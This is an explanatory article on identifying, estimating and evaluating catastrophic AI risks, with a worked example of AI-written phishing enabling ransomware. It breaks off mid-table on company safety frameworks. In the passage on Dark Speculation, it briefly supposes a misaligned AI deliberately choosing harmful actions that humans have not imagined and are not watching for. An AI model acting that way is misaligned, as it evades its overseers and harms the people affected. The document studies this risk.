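# Identifying, estimating and evaluating catastrophic risks from AI systems

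## The three stages of a risk assessment

Assessing catastrophic AI risk means identifying what could go wrong with an AI system on a very large scale, estimating how likely and how bad that would be, and evaluating whether the risk is acceptable. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reports that in one survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies trying to build AGI should assess risks before they deploy a system. AGI here means AI that performs as well as people, or better, on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

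Risk managers in other industries divide an assessment into three stages, a method that predates AI. They identify what could go wrong, estimate how probable and how severe it is, and evaluate whether the risk is acceptable. The vocabulary comes largely from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 31000, or ISO's *Risk management* (2018), gives general guidelines for any organisation. ISO 31073 provides the matching vocabulary and went to a final vote as ISO's *Risk management* (2021). Guide 51, or ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), is for people who draft safety standards for products. The three documents describe broadly the same process but differ on several terms.

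### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. An AI system that writes fluent, persuasive messages is a hazard even before anyone misuses it. A scenario is the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm.

The standards define risk differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000 defines it much more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes welcome effects. The broad definition suits a company that wants to manage its investments and its fire hazards with one procedure. It fits less well when the people at risk are outside the company, because the objectives are the company's own. If a developer has no objective that concerns the victims of fraud, their losses enter its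 assessment only through lawsuits or bad publicity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) deals with this by taking the order of the stages from ISO 31000 and giving Guide 51 priority on content. The narrower definition also has a drawback, because a collapse of political order is hard to describe as damage to health, property or the environment.

The names of the stages also differ. ISO divides risk assessment into risk identification, risk analysis and risk evaluation. Identification is the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks", including their sources, causes and potential consequences, while analysis means understanding a risk and determining its level. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, however, "risk analysis" covers both finding the hazards and estimating the risk. A company that announces a finished risk analysis may therefore have searched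 for hazards, or it may only have estimated the risks from a list it took as given. "Risk estimation" is a less ambiguous name for the second stage, although Guide 51 uses the idea without giving it its own entry. ISO's 2009 vocabulary, reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, had a note that risk analysis includes risk estimation, but ISO deleted the note in the 2021 draft.

To evaluate a risk, assessors compare the estimate with a risk criterion, the level above which they will not accept the risk. The standards agree on this step but differ on where the criterion comes from. ISO derives it from the organisation's objectives and circumstances, though laws and standards can supply it too. ISO/IEC uses the term "tolerable risk" and ties it to "the current values of society". The choice between them matters a good deal for a technology whose accidents would mainly harm people outside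 the organisation.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition that shows how the stages fit together. To ask "what is the risk?", they argued, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a "set of triplets":

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. The set can be written as a table with one row per scenario. Identification supplies the rows and describes the kind of harm each scenario leads to. Estimation fills in the probabilities and the size of the consequences. Evaluation compares the finished table with a criterion.

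A common shortcut, explained in TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*, is to multiply each probability by its consequence and add up the products, which gives an expected loss in, say, euros per year. This single number is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a remote enormous one. Kaplan and Garrick keep the whole list of probabilities and consequences. They also give a version with cumulative probabilities, which shows how likely the damage is to reach or exceed a given level. For catastrophic risk, the most damaging outcomes on that list are the ones of interest.

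### One attack through all three stages

Ziosi and colleagues sketch a case that is simple enough to follow from beginning to end. Moderately resourced criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They use AI to collect email addresses, produce the malware and write phishing messages, which trick an employee into opening an attachment or giving away a password. Consider only the messages, and suppose that a developer wants to know whether to release a system that can write them. (The figures below are made up, and round.)

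The developer starts with identification. ISO/IEC ask assessors to consider a product's intended use and also its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which they define as unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Fraud is not an intended use of a writing assistant, but it is easy to predict. So the assessors enter a scenario in the first row of the table, with no numbers yet: a gang uses the system to write messages, an employee opens one, the gang gets into the firm's network and locks its files, and the firm loses money.

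According to Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. In this case, the assessors need to know how many employees receive the messages, how often one of them opens the attachment, and whether the firm can restore its files from backups. The AI system probably changes the first two but not the backups.

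Suppose the country has 100,000 small firms. Without the system, each has a 1% chance per year of suffering such an attack, at an average loss of $200,000. That makes 1,000 expected attacks and an expected loss of $200 million a year. With the system on the market, the assessors estimate the chance at 1.5%, which raises the expected totals to 1,500 attacks and $300 million a year. The marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the risk in a chosen baseline without it, which here is $100 million a year.

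The developer decided beforehand not to release a system that would raise expected losses by more than 50 million dollars a year, compared with a world without that system. In the evaluation stage, it finds that the estimate is twice this limit, so the risk is unacceptable and the developer has to reduce it. It begins to block accounts that produce such messages in bulk, and the assessors estimate the risk again. They now expect a rise of 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.5, which means 200 extra attacks and 40 million dollars in extra losses a year. This is below the limit, so the system passes.

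Each stage can go wrong in its own way, and the case is small enough to show how.

The first problem is a missing scenario. The same messages could reach a contractor that runs the computer networks of several hundred hospitals, and a gang that got in there could shut down all of them at once. If the system, even with the blocking in place, adds a 2% chance per year of such an event, and the damage would be $5 billion, the expected loss from this scenario alone is $100 million a year. The true total is then $140 million a year, nearly three times what the developer was willing to accept. The assessors' figure of $40 million was correct for the scenarios they had listed, and more careful work on the small firms would not have brought it any closer to $140 million. Expected loss also hides the difference between 500 attacks on small firms and a one-in-fifty chance of closing the hospitals,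 since both come to $100 million a year.

An assessment can also fail because its estimate is wrong. Suppose the testers gave the system only a few attempts at each message, with poor instructions, and concluded from the clumsy results that attacks would rise by 0.1 points. The estimate would fall to 20 million dollars and the developer would release the system without any blocking, while the real figure would be 100 million. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a current problem, since testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its later users will have. An alarming test result can also overstate the risk. If gangs already write well enough and have trouble mainly with collecting the ransom, better prose will add few attacks.

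The evaluation can be wrong even when the list of risks and the estimates are right. Suppose the assessors report that a system would add 100 million dollars in ransomware damage. The managers then note that a rival's system, already on sale, adds 90 million. Compared with the rival's system, their own adds only 10 million, so they release it. They have replaced the baseline they fixed beforehand with a more convenient one, without learning anything new about ransomware. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use a variety of baselines in practice, including competitors' models.

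These errors differ in how easily someone else can catch them. Attack statistics and insurance claims will eventually reveal a wrong estimate, and an outsider who has both the criterion and the estimate can quickly check the verdict. A missing scenario leaves no row to check. Analysts call doubt about what the list leaves out "completeness uncertainty", and studying the listed rows more closely does not reduce it. According to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". By that definition, the developer could have called its system safe even though it had missed the hospital scenario.

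### Two meanings of "evaluation"

In AI research, an "evaluation", or "eval", is usually a test of a model, whereas in risk management it means comparing an estimated risk with a criterion. Both meanings appear in the same documents.

Ziosi and colleagues place model evaluations (capability tests, in plainer terms) under risk analysis because they measure what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses. In the phishing case, a capability test might send AI-written messages to volunteers and count how many of them click. The result helps estimate the chance that an employee opens the attachment, which is one part of the probability. Estimates of the number of gangs that would use the system, the state of the firms' backups and the size of the losses have to come from other sources. The developer also cannot determine from a click rate how much added loss is acceptable.

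A company that says its model "passed its evaluations" is reporting test results, which don't show whether anyone also compared an estimated risk with a criterion. Many developers combine testing with this comparison by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a decision, in place of a risk criterion.

### Why the stages overlap in practice

Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories to find ones that AI companies could apply to catastrophic risk. They selected ten and assigned each to one stage. Following ISO 31000, they use "analysis" to mean estimation together with the study of causes and safeguards that supports it.

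| Stage | Technique | What the assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Develop possible futures and look for risks in them |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Start from a risk and keep asking how it might occur |
| Identification | Typologies and taxonomies | Sort risks into categories, which can bring others to light |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draw the causes and consequences of an issue and their interactions |
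| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect and combine expert judgments, mostly forecasts |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how likely contributing events are and how they correlate |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Draw causes and consequences of a risk, with the controls that should prevent or limit it |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Reason back from an undesired event to controls that may not work |
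| Evaluation | Checklists | Answer standard questions, often for routine decisions |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Place each risk on a grid, for instance of likelihood against consequence |

Koessler and Schuett do not think the ten techniques are enough, and want companies to run capability tests as well. Their own descriptions of the techniques show that the three stages overlap. Cross-impact analysis is not classed as an identification technique, but it can produce new scenarios. System-theoretic process analysis reasons backwards from a bad outcome much as the fishbone method does, though the two are assigned to different stages. A risk matrix, used for evaluation, depends on somebody having already estimated likelihood and severity.

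IEC 31010, the catalogue of assessment techniques from which Koessler and Schuett started, separates identification from analysis less sharply. Several of its techniques serve both purposes, as Ziosi and colleagues note. One is the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to a parameter of a system. Applying "more" to the number of messages an account sends per hour, for example, leads the team to consider bulk phishing. The team then begins to analyse the risk by looking at possible causes and consequences. Failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team examines how each element of a system could fail and with what effect, also serves both purposes, as do fault trees, event trees and bow ties.

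The overlap comes partly from loose labelling, but also from the way analysts estimate probabilities. To estimate how probable a scenario is, an analyst has to break it into steps, and examining a step closely tends to reveal another way for things to go wrong. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether small firms can restore their files will ask who looks after the backups. The answer may be an outside contractor, and the next question is who else that contractor works for. An analyst trying to improve one number could have found the hospitals this way, but could also have missed them by simply taking an average figure for backups from a survey.

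Guide 51 therefore describes a loop in which the assessors identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk, reduce it if it is not tolerable, and then repeat these steps. ISO/IEC also warn that a measure against one risk can create another. For example, if the developer's blocking of bulk messages also stopped a hospital from sending urgent notices to its patients, the assessors would add a new row to the table for that risk.

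### How bad is catastrophic?

The word "catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Koessler and Schuett use it loosely for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and they include human extinction. Some US laws on frontier AI set much lower thresholds, near 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, borrows such legal thresholds, using more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. One expert survey uses a threshold of 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars, and one forecasting panel uses the death of 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people.

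Measured in lives, the highest of these thresholds is about 16 million times the lowest. Two people may therefore give very different probabilities for an "AI catastrophe" while agreeing entirely about what will happen, so an estimate is close to meaningless without its threshold. The invented attack on the hospitals, which costs 5 billion dollars, would be a catastrophe under the money threshold in those laws. To meet the survey's threshold, it would have to cost twenty times as much or kill a million people.

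## How unlisted hazards change a risk estimate

Adding up expected losses covers only the scenarios that somebody has listed. The whole risk is that sum plus a remainder for everything left out:

total expected loss = (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N) + U

The terms in brackets come from the rows of the assessors' table, and U is the risk from hazards not listed there. In the ransomware case, the rows added up to $40 million a year, and U, which came from the hospital attack, was $100 million.

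Suppose the assessors first estimate the listed losses at between $20 million and $60 million, then narrow the range to between $38 million and $42 million after a year of collecting attack statistics. The range is now a tenth as wide, but the true total is still $140 million. The top of the old range was $80 million below that total and the top of the new one is $98 million below it, so anyone who reads the range as an estimate of the total risk is slightly worse off than before.

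In a real assessment nobody knows U, and whatever analysts can learn about it has to come from somewhere other than the table.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear regulators have a detailed vocabulary for this problem. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which model how a reactor accident could unfold. It separates chance variation, such as which pump happens to fail in a given year, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. It then divides epistemic uncertainty into three types.

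Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into the model, such as the share of employees who open the attachment in the phishing case. Analysts describe this uncertainty with a probability distribution, sometimes based on experts' estimates, and carry it through the calculation so that the answer is a range.

Model uncertainty arises when there are several defensible ways to represent something and no consensus on which is right. For example, attacks might rise in proportion to the number of messages, or they might level off because gangs run out of people to negotiate ransoms. Analysts usually pick one assumption and then check how much the result changes under a different one.

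Completeness uncertainty comes from what a risk model leaves out, and some of these gaps are known. A nuclear power plant's risk model may not cover earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. Analysts may skip fires started by earthquakes to save effort, and they commonly leave out ageing and organisational problems because there is no agreed way to model them.

For a known gap, Drouin and colleagues recommend either extending the model or doing a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation meant to show that the missing item can't matter much. If the developer's assessors had thought of the hospitals but had no time to study them, they could have calculated an upper bound. It would have come to $100 million, twice the developer's limit, so they would have had to study the hospitals after all. If the bound had been $1 million, they could have proceeded without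 doing so.

Analysts can bound only the scenarios they can name. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work for unknown gaps, which they leave to other measures such as safety margins. A reactor vessel built stronger than the calculated accidents require may also withstand an accident that nobody calculated. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a release limit stricter than the estimate alone requires, though it is hard to say how much stricter without some idea of U.

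### Six levels of treating uncertainty

Assessments also differ in how much of their uncertainty they express. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treatment, numbered 0 to 5. The right-hand column below applies them, using invented figures, to the ransomware attacks on small firms before any are blocked.

| Level | What the analysts produce | Ransomware example |
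|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard and the ways it could lead to harm | AI-written messages could help gangs get into firms |
| 1 | A worst case | Gangs hit all 100,000 firms, at a cost of $20 billion |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | Attacks rise by at most 1 percentage point, or $200 million a year |
| 3 | A best estimate | Attacks rise by 0.5 points, or $100 million a year |
| 4 | A probability for each size of loss | There is a 10% chance that the extra losses exceed $150 million |
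| 5 | Several such curves, one for each set of assumptions | That chance is between 5% and 30%, depending on the assumptions |

A higher-level analysis gives more information about the listed scenarios but takes more work, and level 0 or level 1 may be enough for an easy decision. But every level above 0 depends on the hazards identified at level 0. In this example, nobody thought of the hospitals, so even the worst case covers only small firms' losses and omits the patients who might die. A level 5 analysis can therefore leave out as much risk from unlisted hazards as a level 1 analysis of the same list.

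### When the argument for a low risk is wrong

A different approach is to ask how likely the whole assessment is to be mistaken. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) started from the observation that the probability of catastrophe given in a report is conditional on the report's argument being sound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so X can happen in two ways that exclude each other, and their probabilities add up:

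P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applied to both terms, this gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under 1 in a million, to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

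Unlisted hazards are part of that second term. Anyone who concludes that a system's total risk is 1 in a million is also claiming that no important scenario is missing, and a missing scenario is one way the argument can fail. Ord and colleagues divide such failures into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations. Their example of a failed model is the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

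Ord and colleagues collected some rough indications of how often arguments are flawed. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these figures comes from risk assessments, let alone assessments of AI, but they make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

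Ord and colleagues' main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself, and put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was supposed to bound. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument did have a flaw. Physicists had taken the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound was even lower, below 1 in a trillion, so a flawed argument doesn't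 have to mean a higher risk.

Some physicists have quoted much smaller numbers. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). When the number is that small, any realistic chance of a flaw makes the first term of the formula negligible compared with the second.

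The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this value is. In the worked example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 makes the total about a hundred times the reported figure, while changing it to 1 in 100,000 makes the total only about a tenth higher than reported. The formula is therefore more useful for finding out what someone has to believe to accept a report than for calculating the total. For the total to stay below 2 in a million, a reader who accepts a 1% chance of a flaw also has to believe that the risk is no more than about 1 in 10,000 if the argument is flawed.

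Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a reported risk of 10% as raise it, but it will tend to raise a reported risk of 1 in a billion, because practically any other value is higher. No argument is ever certain, so the second term, which covers the chance that the argument is wrong, never disappears. It can shrink if someone supplies a further argument that doesn't depend on the first. Mangano's analysis of black holes at CERN gave one argument that they would decay, another in case they didn't, and a third for black holes that were both stable and uncharged. Ord and colleagues also apply the reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% is enough to raise the estimate about a hundredfold.

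This correction matters most for documents that call a risk negligible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny, and the correction barely changes estimates that large. Ord and colleagues give the example of the difference between 10% and 10.001%.

### Counting what two searches missed

Using the flawed-argument formula requires guessing the chance that a scenario is missing. Two older statistical methods are meant to improve on that guess by using data from the searches.

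Capture-recapture comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later sees how many of a second catch carry a mark. With hazards, two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 40 are 40% of the total, which must be 100:

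estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different hazards (40 + 30 − 12), so the estimate implies that both missed another 42. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain after two reviewers have inspected a program. The hazard figures here are invented.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard the first team found than one it missed. People with similar training tend to think of the same things, which breaks this assumption. For example, suppose a system has 200 hazards, 50 obvious and 150 obscure, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 4% chance of finding each obscure one. On average each team will list 36 hazards, and about 18 will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is then 36 × 36 / 18 = 72. Since the teams have found 54 between them,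 they conclude that about 18 are missing, when the real number is 146.

The estimate will instead be far too high if one team consists of biologists who look only for biological hazards and the other of security engineers who look only for hacking, because their lists will overlap very little. Even with independent teams, a small overlap makes the estimate unreliable. If the two lists had shared 9 hazards instead of 12, the estimate would have been 133, and with 15 it would have been 80. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same hazard, since "phishing" and "phishing a hospital's contractor" could be one entry or two.

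The Good-Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only one collection of reports. Suppose that a developer has 200 reports of things going wrong, sorts them by type, and finds that 30 types occur exactly once. The chance that the next report will be of a new type is then about

30 / 200 = 15%

To see why, suppose each of the 200 reports in turn were the newest. Thirty of them would be of a type not found among the other 199. If the next report comes from the same source as these, it should be of a new type about as often, or about 15% of the time.

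Good-Turing does not estimate how many types remain undiscovered. The 15% could consist of a few fairly common types or thousands of very rare ones. The estimate also covers only what people would report. If users never notice a kind of failure, or a company's form has no place for it, that kind can't appear among the 30 or in the next report.

Neither method measures severity. The 42 unseen hazards in the first calculation might all be minor, or one of them might be the hospital attack. To convert a count into U, someone would have to estimate the probabilities and losses of hazards that nobody has described. The problem is worse for catastrophic scenarios, because a type of event that accounts for one report in 10,000 will probably be absent from the first 200 and adds almost nothing to the 15%, however many people it might kill.

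Both methods also work only if the set of hazards stays the same between the searches and the use of the estimate. A biologist's estimate is of little use if a river floods and brings new fish into the lake. AI developers regularly add hazards by giving their systems new abilities. If the writing assistant in the phishing case gained the ability to operate a computer by itself, it could carry out an attack that it could previously only describe. The estimate of 100 hazards was for a system that could only write, and the 15% came from reports about that system. The teams would have to search again, and a large overlap between their first two lists would be no reason to expect the new list to be short.

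### Probability without a complete list

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt that it makes sense to put probabilities on AI catastrophes while the list of possible catastrophes is incomplete. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with frontier AI people can't complete the list either, and that "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning" as a result. In the standard mathematical theory, a probability belongs to an event within a set of outcomes, and somebody has to be able to describe the events and tell them apart. Drug regulators can do this because they know, for example, what liver damage is when they estimate how often a new drug causes it. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of AI disasters. Carpenter and colleagues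 concede in a footnote that not all probability theorists accept the standard theory's requirements.

The opposing view is that people have always worked with poor probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch, even though they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgments. When a decision can't be avoided, because doing nothing is itself one of the options, there is nothing better than these probabilities to base it on.

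These positions are closer than they look, because an analyst can always add a last row to the table for "anything else". A forecaster doesn't need to list any scenarios to estimate the probability that AI systems will contribute to the deaths of more than a million people before 2035, because that question will have a yes-or-no answer even if the cause is something no one has thought of. But that probability is not enough to fill in the rest of the row. Carpenter and colleagues note that an insurer also needs the distribution of losses once an event has occurred, and that specifying it requires some knowledge of what could go wrong. A developer also needs such knowledge to choose a safeguard.

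A catch-all probability that doesn't list the hazards it covers may be good enough for deciding how much attention AI risk deserves. It won't help anyone price an insurance policy or choose between blocking bulk messages and securing hospital networks. It also has little evidence behind it, because nobody can break it into steps and check each one.

### A model of organised speculation

The proposal in *Dark Speculation* is to lengthen the list on purpose. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined, which they label *solus Deus scit*, or "God alone knows". The total risk is the sum of the three parts:

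total = observed + imagined + unimagined

The last term, U, is the unlisted remainder. In the model, catastrophes of each kind occur at random at an average rate of λ per year and cause an average loss of ξ each, so the expected loss from each kind is λξ per year.

An agency begins by writing a detailed story of one catastrophe, specifying who does what, where, when and to how many people. A phrase such as "a terrorist attack in New York" is not detailed enough. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI tool to choose a toxic compound and spreads it on subway trains that carry 5,000 people that morning. The agency sends the story to insurance underwriters, who set the price of insuring risks, and they estimate the catastrophe's probability and the loss it would cause. The agency adds the result to its running estimate, publishes both, and writes another story. Each round moves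 one catastrophe from the unimagined part to the imagined part.

Carpenter and colleagues calculate what someone loses by not doing this. Suppose an analyst who doesn't speculate still has a probability π of noticing a given imagined risk by accident. On average, that analyst's estimate falls short by

(1 − π) λξ

The hospital attack has an expected frequency (λ) of 0.02 per year and a loss (ξ) of $5 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it anyway will leave out, on average, 70% of that loss, or $70 million a year. The model also implies that speculation helps most in the early rounds, before casual thinking has turned up the same hazards.

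However, the shortfall is measured against the speculating analyst's estimate, not the truth. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overrated dramatic stories, the analyst who ignored the stories might end up nearer the truth. To guard against this, Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters kept apart, so that the underwriters can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero. They also show that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the procedure can wrongly lead a regulator to delay or prohibit a technology.

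The model does not estimate U either. Carpenter and colleagues leave the unimagined part out of the comparison because, they argue, no human or machine can detect it. After a hundred rounds, the agency would have described a hundred catastrophes but would have no figure for the rest. This affects the decision to stop, because in the model another round is worthwhile as long as its expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting it, and that benefit depends on what nobody has yet imagined. They also warn in a footnote that people who speculate may grow overconfident and underrate what remains.

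Carpenter and colleagues list further limits. The model treats catastrophes as independent, but one newly discovered weakness may lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid can spread to transport and financial markets. Writers may keep writing stories that resemble past ones or suit their own expertise. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, might also deliberately choose harmful actions that humans haven't imagined and so aren't watching for. For that reason, Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories secret, although this would make it harder for separate groups to pool their lists.

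### The comparison with terrorism insurance

The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism, and *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying it for AI. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers faced a risk with little history to learn from. A 2002 law created a programme under which the government pays most of the losses from a terrorist attack above a threshold. Since 2016 the programme has included an annual "data call", in which the Treasury describes an invented attack and asks insurers what it would cost them and the government. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond.

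In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and assumes cloud service returns within a week. In an earlier case involving attacks on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

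This is good evidence that insurers can put a cost on a catastrophe that has never happened, but it supports only part of the AI proposal. The Treasury writes the scenario and the insurers estimate the loss, so the exercise fills in the consequence, xᵢ, of a row that somebody else supplied. Carpenter and colleagues don't describe any question about the probability, pᵢ, which the procedure in *Dark Speculation* also requires. They argue that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but an estimate of losses alone can't do that. The list also grows slowly, at one scenario a year.

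Carpenter and colleagues discuss the objection that AI catastrophes are too large and unpredictable for this method, since a car bomb damages one district while an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others. They reply that the damage would often be familiar. A biological or cyber attack destroys much the same things whether or not AI was involved, so estimates for one event carry over to similar ones. They add that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, that nobody will know whether the method works for AI until someone tries it, and that any policy for frontier AI will have to operate on a large scale. The first reply is the strongest, but it works best for catastrophes that resemble something insurers already know, which are also the least likely to be missing from the list.

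According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, insurers who tried to improve their customers' computer security did little to reduce overall exposure to cyber risk, and many of the most significant AI risks may be even harder to price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. Such a database would improve estimates for observed events, but it would not include events that nobody has yet imagined.

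The comparison with insurance does not hold for the very worst outcomes. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge AI developers according to the risk they create, partly because the government would otherwise have to pay for a disaster. Trout notes that this financial reason does not apply to existential risks, because the government couldn't pay after such a disaster either.

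## How safety frameworks and rules divide the stages

Developers of frontier AI write most of the lists of hazards themselves. In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks, in which a company names the severe risks it will watch for, explains how it will test for them and commits to specific steps if a model becomes dangerously capable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that 16 companies then promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The European Union's AI Act adds binding duties for companies whose general-purpose models may pose "systemic risk". OpenAI and most of its major rivals have signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which commits them to meeting these duties.

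### Four texts, stage by stage

The EU Code keeps the stages fairly distinct. For identification, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the Code lists several kinds of risk source: a model's capabilities, such as skill at hacking; its propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts; its affordances, roughly the tools and access it has; and a remaining group that includes its configuration and context of use. A company then has to estimate each risk, but can do so in almost any format, such as "moderate", "unlikely" beside "high impact", or a percentage range beside a range of damage in euros. Finally, the company applies acceptance criteria and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is still too high, it has to add safeguards and assess again, hold the model back, or withdraw it from the market.

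The safety margin works like the extra strength of a reactor vessel. It has to allow for abilities the model gains after the assessment, abilities the tests missed, and users who bypass or disable the safeguards. In the ransomware case, the developer estimated the risk at $40 million a year against a limit of $50 million, so any margin above 20% would have stopped the release. The developer would then have avoided adding to the risk of the hospital attack, which it had never considered, but only by luck. If the expected losses of small firms had been only $5 million, the margin would have had to exceed 90% to stop the release.

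Letting companies answer in words also limits what outsiders can check. Outsiders can see that $40 million is less than $50 million, but they have to judge "moderate" against another word, which the company may also have chosen.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo from Oxford, compared five company frameworks with the ISO and IEC standards. It found that the frameworks typically name a fixed set of risks and say little about how anyone searched for others. OpenAI does publish its conditions for listing a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring a risk to be measurable ties identification to estimation, because a hazard that nobody can measure is left off the list.

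| Text | Who lists the hazards | How risk is expressed | Who sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | The company, guided by the Code's kinds of risk source | A score, matrix or probability distribution, in words or numbers | The company, which must add a safety margin |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025) | Anthropic | Capability thresholds, each tied to a set of safeguards | Anthropic |
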